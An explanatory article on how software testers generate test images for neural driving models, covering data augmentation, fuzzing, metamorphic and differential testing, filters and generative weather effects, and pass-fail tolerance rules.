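# Data augmentation and fuzzing as test generators for image-based driving models

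## The driving models and the basic ideas of testing them

An image-based driving model is a neural network that takes in pictures from a car's cameras and computes something the car needs to drive, such as a steering angle, a path to follow or labels for the objects in view. Developers train the network on recorded examples instead of writing driving rules into it. The training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs come close to the recorded answers. Developers usually check the trained model on images set aside from the same recordings. Since 2017, software-testing researchers have also used programs that alter existing road images, for example by adding fog or lowering the brightness, and look for alterations that make the model steer or label wrongly. When feedback from earlier attempts guides the choice of the next alteration, the method is a form of fuzzing,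 which testers of ordinary software have used for decades.

### What the models take in and put out

Much of the early work concerns networks that only steer. One example is DAVE-2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The team recorded the road with three cameras behind the windscreen while a person drove, and logged the steering from the car's internal data network. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. Their network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Five of the layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. After training, the network takes a single image from the centre camera and outputs one number for the steering.

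The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The team chose the inverse because r is infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). Training minimised the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the network's command and the target command. The output does not cover speed or braking, and nobody labelled lane markings or road edges for the network.

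At first, the models that testers examined most closely came from a public contest. Udacity, an online-education company, released road images with the steering angles recorded during driving. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) describes the task as predicting the angle from the images alone. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) picked three high-ranking entries, partly because all three ran on Keras, the software library their testing tool supported.

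| Model | Place | Input | Network | Neurons | Published error | Error measured by Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 2nd | Differences among three consecutive images | Three convolutional networks, merged by a final layer | 18,899 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Chauffeur | 3rd | Single images, then features from the previous 100 images | A convolutional network feeding an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next | 1,940 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
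| Epoch | 6th | Single images | One convolutional network | 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Two of Rambo's three component networks follow NVIDIA's design. No trained version of Epoch was public, so Tian and colleagues trained one from its developers' instructions. The steering angle in the Udacity data runs from −25 to +25 degrees, and dividing by 25 puts it between −1 and 1, so an output error of 0.2 equals five degrees. *DeepTest* labels the table's errors "mean squared error", but they are probably root mean squared errors, because the contest ranked entries by that measure and its winner scored about 0.05.

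Newer driving models have richer inputs and outputs. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how NVIDIA's system, later named PilotNet, moved from producing a steering command to producing a trajectory. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, provides eight camera views, a route command (straight, left or right) and the car's recent motion, from which the model must predict the car's path over the next five seconds. A single steering angle is still the easiest case for explaining the tests, because a tester can compare two outputs by subtracting one from the other.

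### Held-out testing

Before training, developers divide their labelled images into parts. They fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings of the learning procedure, and keep a test set back for the end. For a steering model the label is whatever angle the human driver applied, so the scoring is mechanical. If the model gives angle $\theta_i$ for test image $i$ and the driver's recorded angle was $\hat{\theta}_i$, the score over $n$ images is

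$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_i)^2.$$

In their survey *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain that developers test a model to estimate how it will perform on future data. Developers do not have that data, so they use a test set in its place, and the quality of the estimate depends on how well the test set represents future data.

This goes wrong in rare conditions, first because a few images barely change the average error. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes, such as debris on the road or complicated encounters with pedestrians. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about three in ten of the results, or roughly 0.03% of the driving. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images would contain three unusual ones. Suppose the model is off by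 2.5 degrees on every ordinary image, a squared error of 0.01 on the scaled range, and steers fully left on the three unusual images where the driver steered fully right, a squared error of 4. The average rises from 0.0100 to 0.0112, which a developer comparing two versions of the model could easily take for noise. Fog and heavy rain are more common in many places than Waymo's unusual scenes, but the same thing happens with any condition that makes up a small share of the recordings.

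A model can have a low average error even if it ignores the road. Xu and colleagues note that some researchers found that extrapolating the car's past motion, without any camera images, scored well on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset.

The other reason is that a condition missing from all the recordings is also missing from the test set. The PilotNet team ran into this problem while preparing a public demonstration in Las Vegas for January 2017. They set up during an unusual rainy spell and tuned the car with data recorded on the demonstration course. Then the sun came out and the car drove worse. When the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, the car failed to stay in its lane. Bojarski and colleagues fixed both problems by retraining on site with different lighting and different objects at the edge of the track. Test images split off from the original recordings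 would have contained little sunshine and none of the new banners, however carefully the team split them.

### The oracle problem

The obvious remedy is to test on more images, including strange ones, but each test also needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether the output is right or wrong. No general oracle exists for driving images. Testers call this the oracle problem.

For a recorded image, the driver's steering angle can serve as the expected output, but only as an approximate one, because a car can safely tolerate small variations and there is usually no single correct angle. An image generated by a program has no driver's angle to compare against. Tian and colleagues point out that a detailed specification of the right angle for every possible image would essentially recreate the logic of a human driver. Such a specification could steer the car without the network.

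Scoring a model against stored labels can hide the problem of judging its output on unlabelled inputs. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, observe that two research communities use "testing" differently. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean estimating a model's accuracy on validation and test data while they build it. Software testers use the word more broadly, to include checking how a component behaves inside a larger system and how robust it is. Accuracy estimation uses data that already has labels, but this broader testing soon needs correct answers for inputs that nobody has labelled. Most of the methods for generating driving tests come from people who do the broader kind.

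### Fuzzing, metamorphic testing and differential testing

Fuzzing got its name from a 1988 class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin. Miller's team fed random input to Unix utilities, the operating system's small standard programs, and crashed 25 to 33 percent of those they tried. Many later fuzzers start from existing files, called seeds. To fuzz a library that reads PNG images, a tester supplies some valid PNG files. The fuzzer flips bits or moves blocks of data in a seed and runs the library on the altered file. The common coverage-guided version keeps the file for further alteration if it made the library execute code that no earlier file had reached.

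The oracle in this kind of fuzzing takes almost no effort to build, because a program that crashes or hangs has failed. In the driving version, the seeds are road images and the alterations are transformations such as blur or added rain. A steering network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so it does not crash on a strange one. It returns a number, and nothing about that number shows whether it is wrong. Fuzzing therefore supplies inputs for driving models but does not solve the oracle problem, which two older techniques partly solve.

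Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are consistent, so the tester does not need to know the correct output for either input. For example, it is hard to know what a program that computes sines to 100 digits should return for 1.234. But sin(π − x) equals sin x, so a tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, and if the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For a driving model, the relation might be that the steering barely changes when light rain appears in the image, though how much change to allow is a separate decision. Satisfying such a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A sine program that always returned zero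 would satisfy the equation, and a network that always steered straight ahead would pass every test that requires only unchanged steering.

Differential testing compares several programs that should do the same job. If a tester compiles one well-defined piece of C code with two compilers and the resulting programs print different numbers, at least one compiler has a fault. The tester does not need to know the right number beforehand. Two steering networks trained on the same data can be compared in the same way. If one steers left and the other steers right for the same image, at least one is probably wrong. Marijan and Gotlieb note that the tester must run several systems for each input and that an error shared by all of them goes unnoticed. The second drawback seems particularly relevant to driving networks, since networks trained on the same recordings can easily make the same mistakes.

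### Augmentation for training and for testing

Developers were using most of the operations that produce test images before the tests existed, for data augmentation. This means adding altered copies of images to the training set so that the model learns from more situations than the cameras recorded. DAVE-2 depended on augmentation because careful human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car getting back there. Bojarski and colleagues added images that showed the car off-centre or pointing the wrong way, some from the two side cameras and the rest made by geometrically distorting the nearest camera's view. They drew the size of each artificial shift or rotation from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation that they had measured in human drivers. They also changed the label of each altered image to a steering command that would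 bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds.

In training, the altered image comes with a target answer, and the procedure changes the model's weights to bring its output closer to that answer. In testing, the weights stay fixed, and the tester runs the trained model on the altered image and records a failure if the output violates a specified relation. The word "augmentation" can refer to either use. *TigAug* (2025), for instance, has the subtitle "Data Augmentation for Testing Traffic Light Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems". The same image cannot serve both purposes, because a model's success on an image from its own training set is weak evidence of how it will perform on other images.

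Reusing the code carries a less obvious risk. An early version of PilotNet, driving a wheeled robot called the Husky, followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The NVIDIA team suspected that the network could recover from sideways shifts but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added training images in which every pixel moved left or right by the same amount, each labelled with a steering correction, and the robot stayed on the path. Tian and colleagues also shift whole images by a fixed number of pixels, but their tests expect the steering to stay about the same when the shift is small. The difference hardly matters for a very small shift. As the shift grows, a network that has learned NVIDIA's steering corrections well will look worse and worse under Tian and colleagues' rule.

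### Two meanings of "negative test"

In ordinary software, a negative test usually gives a program input that it should reject, and the program passes if it does so. NIST's *Negative Testing*, a lexicon entry on the US standards agency's site, gives the example of typing a letter where the program requires a number and observing an error message. OpenSSF's *Negative Testing* (2025), from a foundation for open-source security, lists "invalid input testing" as another name for the practice.

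An older, wider definition in *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, from the American software-testing board ASTQB, counts any test that aims to show that a system does not work as negative testing. The glossary has a separate entry, "invalid testing", for inputs that should be rejected. Work on driving models needs the wider sense, because there a negative test case is a generated input meant to make the model break a property that it should satisfy. A typical example is an image of a road in light fog. A car can reasonably encounter such a scene, and rejecting the image would not help the passengers, so the model passes only if it steers properly. The image would not count as negative under ISTQB's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing*, which refers to using a system in a way that nobody intended, since people do intend to drive in fog.

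With ordinary programs, people rarely confuse the two senses, because the program itself rejects invalid inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a square-root function, which should raise an exception when it receives a negative number. A network that classifies animal pictures has no such check. It accepts any array of numbers with the right dimensions, so it returns the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car.

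Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, formally describe how conventional components and neural networks differ in handling invalid inputs. The specification of a conventional component maps each input to either an ordinary output or an error value $e$, and the code typically checks validity first and then branches. A network usually has no $e$ among its possible outputs, and it processes valid and invalid images through largely the same neurons and outputs the same kind of number for both.

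Suppose a fuzzer starts with an image of a straight road, for which the model outputs 0, and adds so much fog that the image becomes a uniform grey. The model now outputs 0.3, or 7.5 degrees, and the test program records a failure because the steering changed so much. Now suppose the fog is thin, the road is plainly visible and the model again outputs 0.3. This is a steering error that an engineer should worry about. No human could have steered from the grey image either, so the model's fault there is at most that it had no way to withhold an output. The log shows 0.3 in both cases, so someone has to look at the images or build a separate check to do so.

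## Choosing the image transformations and their strength

Testers must choose which image transformations to use and how strong to make each one. If they add fog to road images, for example, nearly every model passes when the fog is very thin, while very thick fog leaves only a grey image from which nobody could steer. Early tool developers made both choices largely by their own judgement. Later teams have been more systematic, although most still set the limits by looking at pictures.

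### The nine transformations in *DeepTest*

Tian and colleagues wanted test images that a car's camera might plausibly record, so they chose nine operations that imitate changes in light, weather, focus or camera position. Two of these are plain arithmetic. A digital image stores each pixel as a number, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, or as three such numbers if the image is in colour. To change the brightness, the tool adds a constant β to every number. To change the contrast, it multiplies every number by a constant α:

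$$I'(x,y)=I(x,y)+\beta \qquad\qquad I'(x,y)=\alpha\, I(x,y)$$

Suppose the asphalt in a grey image has the value 90 and a lane marking has the value 220. Adding β = 50 raises the asphalt to 140. The marking would rise to 270, but the format's maximum is 255, so image software stores 255 and the gap between marking and road shrinks from 130 to 115. Multiplying by α = 1.8 instead raises the asphalt to 162 and the marking to 396, which the software again stores as 255, leaving a gap of 93. Tian and colleagues show example failures at both settings.

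So in this image, raising the "contrast" makes the marking harder to see. At α = 3.0, the top of the tested range, the asphalt also reaches 255 and the marking vanishes. In a darker image with asphalt at 30 and the marking at 73, the same α gives 90 and 219, and the marking stands out far better. Because the same setting can help on one seed image and ruin another, it is hard to choose one strength for a whole set.

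Four more operations move the pixels around. They are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Each has a matrix $M$ that turns a pixel's old coordinates into new ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=M\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$M_{\text{translate}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&t_x\\0&1&t_y\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{\text{scale}}=\begin{pmatrix}s_x&0&0\\0&s_y&0\end{pmatrix}$$

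$$M_{\text{shear}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&s_x&0\\s_y&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{\text{rotate}}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos q&-\sin q&0\\\sin q&\cos q&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A translation with $t_x = t_y = 40$, for instance, moves the pixel at (100, 200) to (140, 240). A horizontal shear with $s_x = -0.1$ shifts each row left by a tenth of its distance from the top edge, so upright posts lean. Photographers use such operations to correct the effects of a badly placed camera, and Tian and colleagues use them to imitate those effects.

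Blur, fog and rain are added with filters that compute each new pixel from the old pixels around it. For blur, an averaging filter takes the mean of a small block, while a Gaussian filter gives the nearest pixels more weight. A median filter takes the middle value of the block, and a bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbours of similar colour, which keeps edges sharper. For fog and rain, the team stacked several ready-made effects from Adobe Photoshop.

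| Transformation | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Brightness | β from 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | α from 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes at once, in steps of 10 |
| Scaling | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
| Horizontal shear | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Blur | Averaging over blocks from 3×3 to 6×6; Gaussian over 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7; median over 3 and 5; one bilateral setting |
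| Fog, rain | No numerical settings published |

Each of the seven operations with numerical settings is applied at ten different settings, so every seed image yields seventy altered copies. Tian and colleagues made 70,000 images this way from 1,000 seeds.

Oddly, the ranges include only brighter images and enlargements, with no darker or smaller images, although a driving model is likely to encounter dusk often. The strongest settings also change the image a lot. If the frame keeps its size, a sixfold enlargement leaves one thirty-sixth of the original view, and a shear of −1.0 tilts a vertical post by 45 degrees. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that after a rotation of 30 degrees it is hard to say what the correct steering would be without looking at the picture, and they exclude settings that raise the model's average error too much from their failure counts.

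*DeepTest* did not apply that precaution to fog. At the thresholds the paper highlights, it recorded 6,339 failures. Fog images produced 4,448 of them, including 4,112 from the model Rambo. About 70% of the failures therefore come from an effect with no published measure of thickness.

### A catalogue of 38 transformations

By the 2020s, testers had dozens of operations to choose from, but they were scattered across many papers. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 types of perturbation from twenty sources and sorted them into eight groups. They searched a database of published research and a preprint server for abstracts that mentioned deep networks, image perturbation and driver assistance, which returned 2,943 results. They ranked the results by citations and date, read from the top,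 followed up references, and stopped when ten studies in a row had added nothing new.

| Group | Types | Types dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, impulse and speckle noise; JPEG artefacts | None |
| Blur and focus | Defocus, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur; low-pass filter | Zoom blur |
| Weather | Frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness, contrast | None |
| Distortion | Elastic warping, pixelation, blending two regions of the image, sharpening | None |
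| Affine | Shear, scaling, translation, rotation, reflection | Shear, rotation, reflection |
| Graphic patterns | Black splatter, dotted lines, zigzags, overlaid edges, black rectangles | None |
| Colour and tone | False colour, phase scrambling, histogram equalisation, white balance, greyscale, saturation, fewer colours | None |
| Generative | Translation between image domains with a neural network, artistic style transfer | Both |

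The catalogue reflects the transformations researchers have often used, which differ somewhat from the conditions cars often meet. It includes zigzag lines drawn over the image, which don't occur in real road scenes, but omits rain, which Tian and colleagues had already used in testing.

Lambertenghi and colleagues looked at examples of every type of transformation and kept the types that left a valid driving image with the same meaning as the original. Shearing pushes parts of the road out of the frame, rotation can turn the scene upside down at large angles, and reflection adds a flipped copy of the picture. They rejected all three because the results can leave even a human unable to name a sensible driving command. They rejected the first generative type because the network works only on images like those it was trained on, and the second because it adds unrealistic textures and colours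 to the scene. They rejected zoom blur only because it was too slow, taking 95.6 milliseconds per image when a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows 33.3. That left 32 types.

The team kept scaling and translation for the steering tests. Translation is a debatable choice because NVIDIA trained PilotNet to correct its steering when the image shifts sideways. In one of the team's two simulators, the car completed only 20% of its runs under translation, the worst result for any transformation type, but some of those failures may have come from the model steering correctly for a shifted image. For a second model, which labels every pixel of an image, the team dropped all affine transformations because they would have had to transform the correct labels in the same way as the image.

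To set the strength, they raised each effect step by step until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the last legible setting as the maximum and divided the range below it into five equal steps. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a stricter version of this procedure, in which three assessors independently raised the strength to the point where a person could no longer confidently infer the right driving action. This criterion is better than understanding the scene because a driver can recognise a street in thick fog but be unable to tell where the lane goes.

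With this calibration, "level five" means the most that a person can cope with for every transformation, so a tester can compare the model's tolerance with a human's. The two can differ widely, as the pixel-labelling model shows. Lambertenghi and colleagues scored it by intersection over union, which divides the area where the model's label and the true label agree by the area that either of them covers, so that 1 is perfect. The average was 0.66 on unaltered images. Changes in brightness never lowered it below 0.65. Fog had no effect at its weakest but cut the score to 0.29 at its strongest, and blending two image regions cut it to 0.20. The model handles brightness about as well as people do, and fog much worse. The comparison depends on the assessors' visual judgement, and one setting still affects dark and bright seed images differently.

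### Moving weather and targeted damage

A filter that draws snow on each image separately produces flakes that jump at random from one frame to the next. This matters for models that compare consecutive frames, such as Rambo, and for any test in which the car moves, but not for a model that processes single images. Leonhard and colleagues therefore added dynamic transformations to their library, including the rain that the catalogue lacked.

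One kind of transformation overlays a film clip on the camera images. Someone records rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare in front of a green screen, and the software makes the green transparent. A buffer matches each clip frame to the right simulator frame so that the effect moves smoothly. Another kind imitates raindrops or snowflakes on the lens. The program treats each one as a particle with a position, size and speed, which change slightly at every frame. Raindrops slide down the glass and may merge, while flakes sink more slowly and drift further sideways. These particles create a moving blind spot, which a uniform haze cannot reproduce.

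The strength of these effects is the clip's opacity, which ranges from 20% to 100% in five steps. At 100% the clip is fully visible, and no assessor checked whether a person could still drive using the resulting image. Whether full opacity is too strong depends on how dense the recorded snowfall is, and users can add their own clips.

Attention-guided transformations alter only part of the image. The program first computes a saliency map, by default with Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region contributed to the network's output. It then uses the map to make a mask that covers the most important pixels, the least important ones or, as a baseline, an equal number chosen at random. It can apply any filter from the library inside this mask. Raindrops can also start at the important spots and slide from there.

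If the mask covers the lane markings, blurring that area removes information a human driver would also use, so a failure is unsurprising. Blurring the least important pixels is in some ways a more revealing test, because a model that follows the road should hardly react to changes in the sky or the trees.

### Transformations for a single task

General filters change the whole image without changing the correct answer. A tester who knows the task can also use transformations that change the answer, as long as the new answer can be computed. *TigAug*, a tool by Lu, Wang and colleagues for testing models that find traffic lights and read their colour, uses both kinds. Seven of its twelve transformations are general: rain, snow, fog, lens flare, overexposure, underexposure and motion blur. The team applies each of these at a single fixed strength, such as a 15×15-pixel filter for motion blur,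 so the results don't show at what strength a model starts to fail.

The other five edit the traffic lights themselves. Each light in the training data has a label that gives its state and two corners of the box around it, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$. The tool updates this label together with the image.

- **Changing colour.** The tool cuts out the light, fills the hole to match the surroundings, swaps red and green, turns the light upside down so that red is again on top, and blends it back in. It changes every red and green light in the picture at once, so that signals that agreed before still agree.
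- **Moving.** Some lights move sideways by exactly the width of their box, $x_i \to x_i + (x_2 - x_1)$, a distance short enough to keep them from landing somewhere absurd.
- **Adding.** The tool pastes in copies of existing lights, from one up to half the original number.
- **Rotating.** Vertical lights become horizontal and the reverse, with red at the top or on the left. A go-left arrow turns into a go-straight arrow, so its label changes too.
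- **Scaling.** The tool extends the scene by 320 pixels in width and 180 in height, fills the margin with invented surroundings and shrinks the whole picture back to its old size. In a 1280×720 image every light ends up at 80% of its former size, as if the camera stood further away.

Lu's team tested four detection models on two public datasets. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many lights the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. Transforming the images lowered the score by 39.8% on average. YOLOv5, the best-known of the four, dropped from 0.615 to 0.422 on the larger dataset. Rotating the lights lowered scores the most (63.9%), just ahead of motion blur (63.5%), and scaling lowered them the least (17.1%).

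Graduate students then spent two person-months reviewing the altered images from the larger dataset and judged 27.9% of them unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, both exposure changes, motion blur and scaling, and between 32% and 56% for the other seven transformations, including rotation and fog. The models' scores fell less when the team removed the unnatural images, so those images caused some of the original drop. The motion-blur result is therefore more convincing than the almost identical one for rotation. But an image can look natural and still be unreadable, and a 15-pixel blur may well hide the colour of a distant lamp.

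### Learned weather

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) criticized the fog and rain effects in *DeepTest*. They found that the fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled smoke, and that the rain was only lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the lens and blurs the view. They argued that with images like these, a tester cannot tell whether a failure comes from a flaw in the model or from the test. Simple filters could not produce snow at all, because snow changes the road and the trees beside it differently.

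Their alternative was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The design they used, UNIT, has an encoder $E_1$ that compresses sunny images into a short code, an encoder $E_2$ that does the same for snowy images, and generators $G_1$ and $G_2$ that turn a code back into a sunny or a snowy image, respectively. Both kinds of image share the same code, so $G_2(E_1(x))$ is a snowy version of the sunny image $x$.

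Training requires no photographs of the same place in both kinds of weather. It rewards the networks for reproducing their own images, for fooling the discriminators, and for getting back to the original after a round trip to snow and back:

$$x \approx G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x))))$$

Translating an image and then reversing the translation discourages the generator from moving the road, because the translated image would have to encode the road's original position. The generator may still move the road despite this.

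The sunny images came from Udacity's recordings. The snow images were 1,000 frames from one YouTube video of a drive in Greenville, North Carolina. The rain images were 1,000 frames from an hour-long video of rain on a car, posted as a relaxation recording. Zhang and colleagues wrote that people could hardly tell the results from real scenes, but they offered only sample pictures as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues ran three steering models from the Udacity contest on the original and translated images and counted every pair of outputs that differed by more than 10 degrees. In snow, the model Autumn had 11,635 such inconsistencies, Chauffeur 4,839 and Rwightman 334. In rain, the numbers were 5,279, 710 and 656. Autumn's count in rain stayed the same when they raised the limit to 20, 30 and 40 degrees, so all of its inconsistencies there exceeded 40 degrees. They suggest that Autumn does worse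 because it doesn't use past images the way Chauffeur does. Another possible explanation is that the failures are due more to flicker in the translated images than to the rain. Autumn computes its input from the apparent motion between frames, but the GAN translates each frame separately, so small differences in how it renders successive frames would register as motion.

### Diffusion models

Newer generators are mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, usually guided by a written description. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using them to repaint images from a driving simulator. In instruction editing, the model receives the image and a command such as "change season to autumn" and can change any part of the image.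 In inpainting, the simulator marks which pixels belong to the road, and the model repaints only the rest. The third method starts with inpainting, then adds some noise to the whole image. A second model removes this noise, using an outline of the original scene to keep the shapes in place, which hides the seam between the original road and its new surroundings.

The settings of these models control strength less directly than β or α does. Instruction editing has one setting for how closely the output follows the text and another for how closely it matches the original image. Setting the first too high changes the shape of the road, and setting the second too high leaves the requested change barely visible. The team chose the values by experiment.

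They drew up 52 conditions, including weather, seasons, times of day and cities. They left out snow and rain because they reasoned that a slippery road may call for different steering even if its shape stays the same, which would make the original steering answer wrong. But they kept "winter", and a diffusion model prompted with that word can easily produce a road that looks snow-covered.

Baresi and colleagues measured realism with a survey, a clear advance on *DeepRoad*. Participants rated images from 1 to 5, with real photographs and plain simulator images mixed in. They rated the third method the most realistic, slightly ahead of inpainting, and instruction editing clearly the least realistic. An automatic check that the road had kept its shape rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of those from the third method and under 1% of the inpainted ones.

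The team then ran four steering models in the simulator under nine of the conditions and counted 600 failures, meaning collisions or departures from the lane. Instruction editing, the method whose pictures people found least realistic, accounts for 411 of these, inpainting for 97 and the third method for 92. Baresi and colleagues say the likely reasons for the higher count include the lower realism of the edited images and their greater distance from the training data. All the pictures had passed the check on road shape, but that check cannot detect strange textures. The inpainting results seem the safer evidence that these models fail when only the scenery changes.

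Diffusion is slow, so to test in a running simulator, the team trained a small, fast GAN for each condition to imitate the diffusion model's output, a technique called distillation. The GANs took 12.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 seconds for the three original methods, and their output was also more consistent from frame to frame. Training 36 of these GANs took more than 150 hours of GPU time.

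### Labels first, or one feature at a time

A generator can also start from the labels and create an image to match them. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) use a simulator to produce a label map, which marks each pixel as road, car, building and so on. A GAN trained on photographs of European streets and their label maps then turns this map into a realistic street image. Nobody has to label the image afterwards, although the GAN sometimes generates something that does not match the map. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) applies the same idea with a diffusion model, which generates road scenes from label maps of real recordings to test an object detector.

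*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) makes narrower changes. It starts with a written rule, for example that the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within ten metres ahead in its lane. The team then lists features that should not affect the rule, such as that vehicle's colour, and uses an image editor to change one of them while keeping everything else the same. These transformations have names but no strength settings. The team altered 100 images ten times for each feature. According to separate classifiers, 93.4% of the altered images still met the rule's condition, in this case that a vehicle was close ahead.

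On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. The model broke the rule in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead turned green, compared with 11.3% when it turned blue and 10.5% when it became a truck. An engineer can act on this result, starting by searching the training data for green cars. Broad edits produced much higher failure rates, but these are harder to act on. When Mozumder and colleagues let the editor change the whole background, the model broke the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane in about 90% of tests. When the editor changed only the lighting, the rate fell to 29.1%.

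Generators can now go beyond altering an image's appearance and produce whole driving clips. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) presents one that lets a user rearrange the vehicles in a recorded scene and renders the result as video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) optimises the behaviour of other vehicles against the model under test.

### Simple filters or learned generators

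| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Most filters timed by Lambertenghi and colleagues | Under 10 ms |
| *TigAug*, average of twelve transformations | 880 ms |
| Instruction editing, Baresi and colleagues | 895 ms |
| Inpainting, same team | 1,245 ms |
| Inpainting with refinement, same team | 2,173 ms |
| Distilled GAN, same team | 12 ms |
| *ReinDriveGen*, 49-frame clips | About 1,200 ms |

The times were measured on different machines and with different image sizes. The filters ran on an ordinary processor, while the diffusion models ran on a powerful graphics card. If computing time is the only concern, filters are clearly the better choice, unless the tester needs so many images of one condition that training a distilled network is worthwhile.

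Control is a stronger argument for filters. A tester can raise β in steps of ten, find the value at which the steering goes wrong, and compare that value between two versions of a model. "Dust storm" and "Tokyo" have no such scale to adjust. A brightness change or mild noise also leaves the edges of the road in place, so the seed image's label very probably still holds, whereas an unconstrained diffusion model changed the road in nearly half of its attempts. When a filtered image causes a failure, the tester knows the cause because the filter changed only one thing.

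The argument for using generators is that they can produce changes that simple filters cannot. Real fog thickens with distance, so a uniform grey layer is wrong in the part of the image where a driver looks for the next bend. A filter that applies the same formula to every pixel also cannot put snow on the verge and slush in the wheel tracks, or turn only the car ahead green. A driving model might therefore pass every filter test and fail in real snow, or fail on a crude fog filter and cope well with real fog.

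Using a generator to make test images more realistic is worth the extra effort only if it succeeds, and there is little evidence that it does. *DeepRoad* includes no measurement of realism, Baresi and colleagues asked a few dozen people about single still images, and neither team compared the generated weather with photographs of the same road in that weather. Until someone does, it makes sense to test broadly with filters first and use generators only for specific conditions that filters cannot imitate. It also makes sense to mask the road so that the generator does not repaint it, except in conditions such as snow, where the road surface itself has to change.

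## Deciding whether the model's output is wrong

After adding fog to a road image and running the model on it, a tester still needs a rule for deciding whether the output passes or fails. A driving requirement such as "The car must stay in its lane in light rain" does not refer to steering angles or single images, so the tester has to decide which seed images it covers, which transformation represents the rain and at what strength, how the output should respond, and how much deviation to allow. The result is an application-specific property, for instance that adding rain up to a given density to any daytime image of a marked road changes the steering angle by at most two degrees.

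A rule that is too strict, or that expects the wrong response, causes false alarms by counting acceptable steering as a failure, while a rule that is too lenient misses dangerous steering.

### From identical steering to a tolerance

The simplest property requires identical steering before and after the change. If the model outputs $\theta_o$ for the original image and $\theta_t$ for the altered one, the strict relation is $\theta_t = \theta_o$. Almost any network will violate it on almost any image, because the output is a real number computed from all the pixels, and changing them nearly always changes the output at least slightly. A change from 2.00 to 2.01 degrees would count as a failure, even though drivers don't steer that precisely.

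In *DeepRoad*, Zhang and colleagues called this relation too strong to be practical, so they counted only differences above a fixed bound. This rule works on unlabelled footage, but it cannot reveal that the model was already wrong on the original. The bound also affects how models compare. In generated rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman were nearly tied at a bound of 10 degrees, but at 20 degrees they had 175 and 92 inconsistencies, and at 40 degrees they had 71 and zero. Zhang and colleagues published the counts for all four bounds they tried, which is better than picking one, but they did not relate any bound to how large a difference a car on a real road can tolerate.

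### A tolerance taken from the model's own errors

Tian and colleagues derived their tolerance from the model's errors on unaltered images. They treated the mean squared error on these images, $\text{MSE}_{orig}$, as error that people already accept from the model, and allowed each altered image λ times as much. If $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human driver's angle for image $i$ and $\theta_{ti}$ is the model's output for the altered version, the rule is

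$$(\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\text{MSE}_{orig}$$

The left side of the rule now compares the model's output on the altered image with the human's angle and no longer includes the model's output on the original image. The rule therefore needs a labelled seed image and assumes that the human's angle is still right after the alteration.

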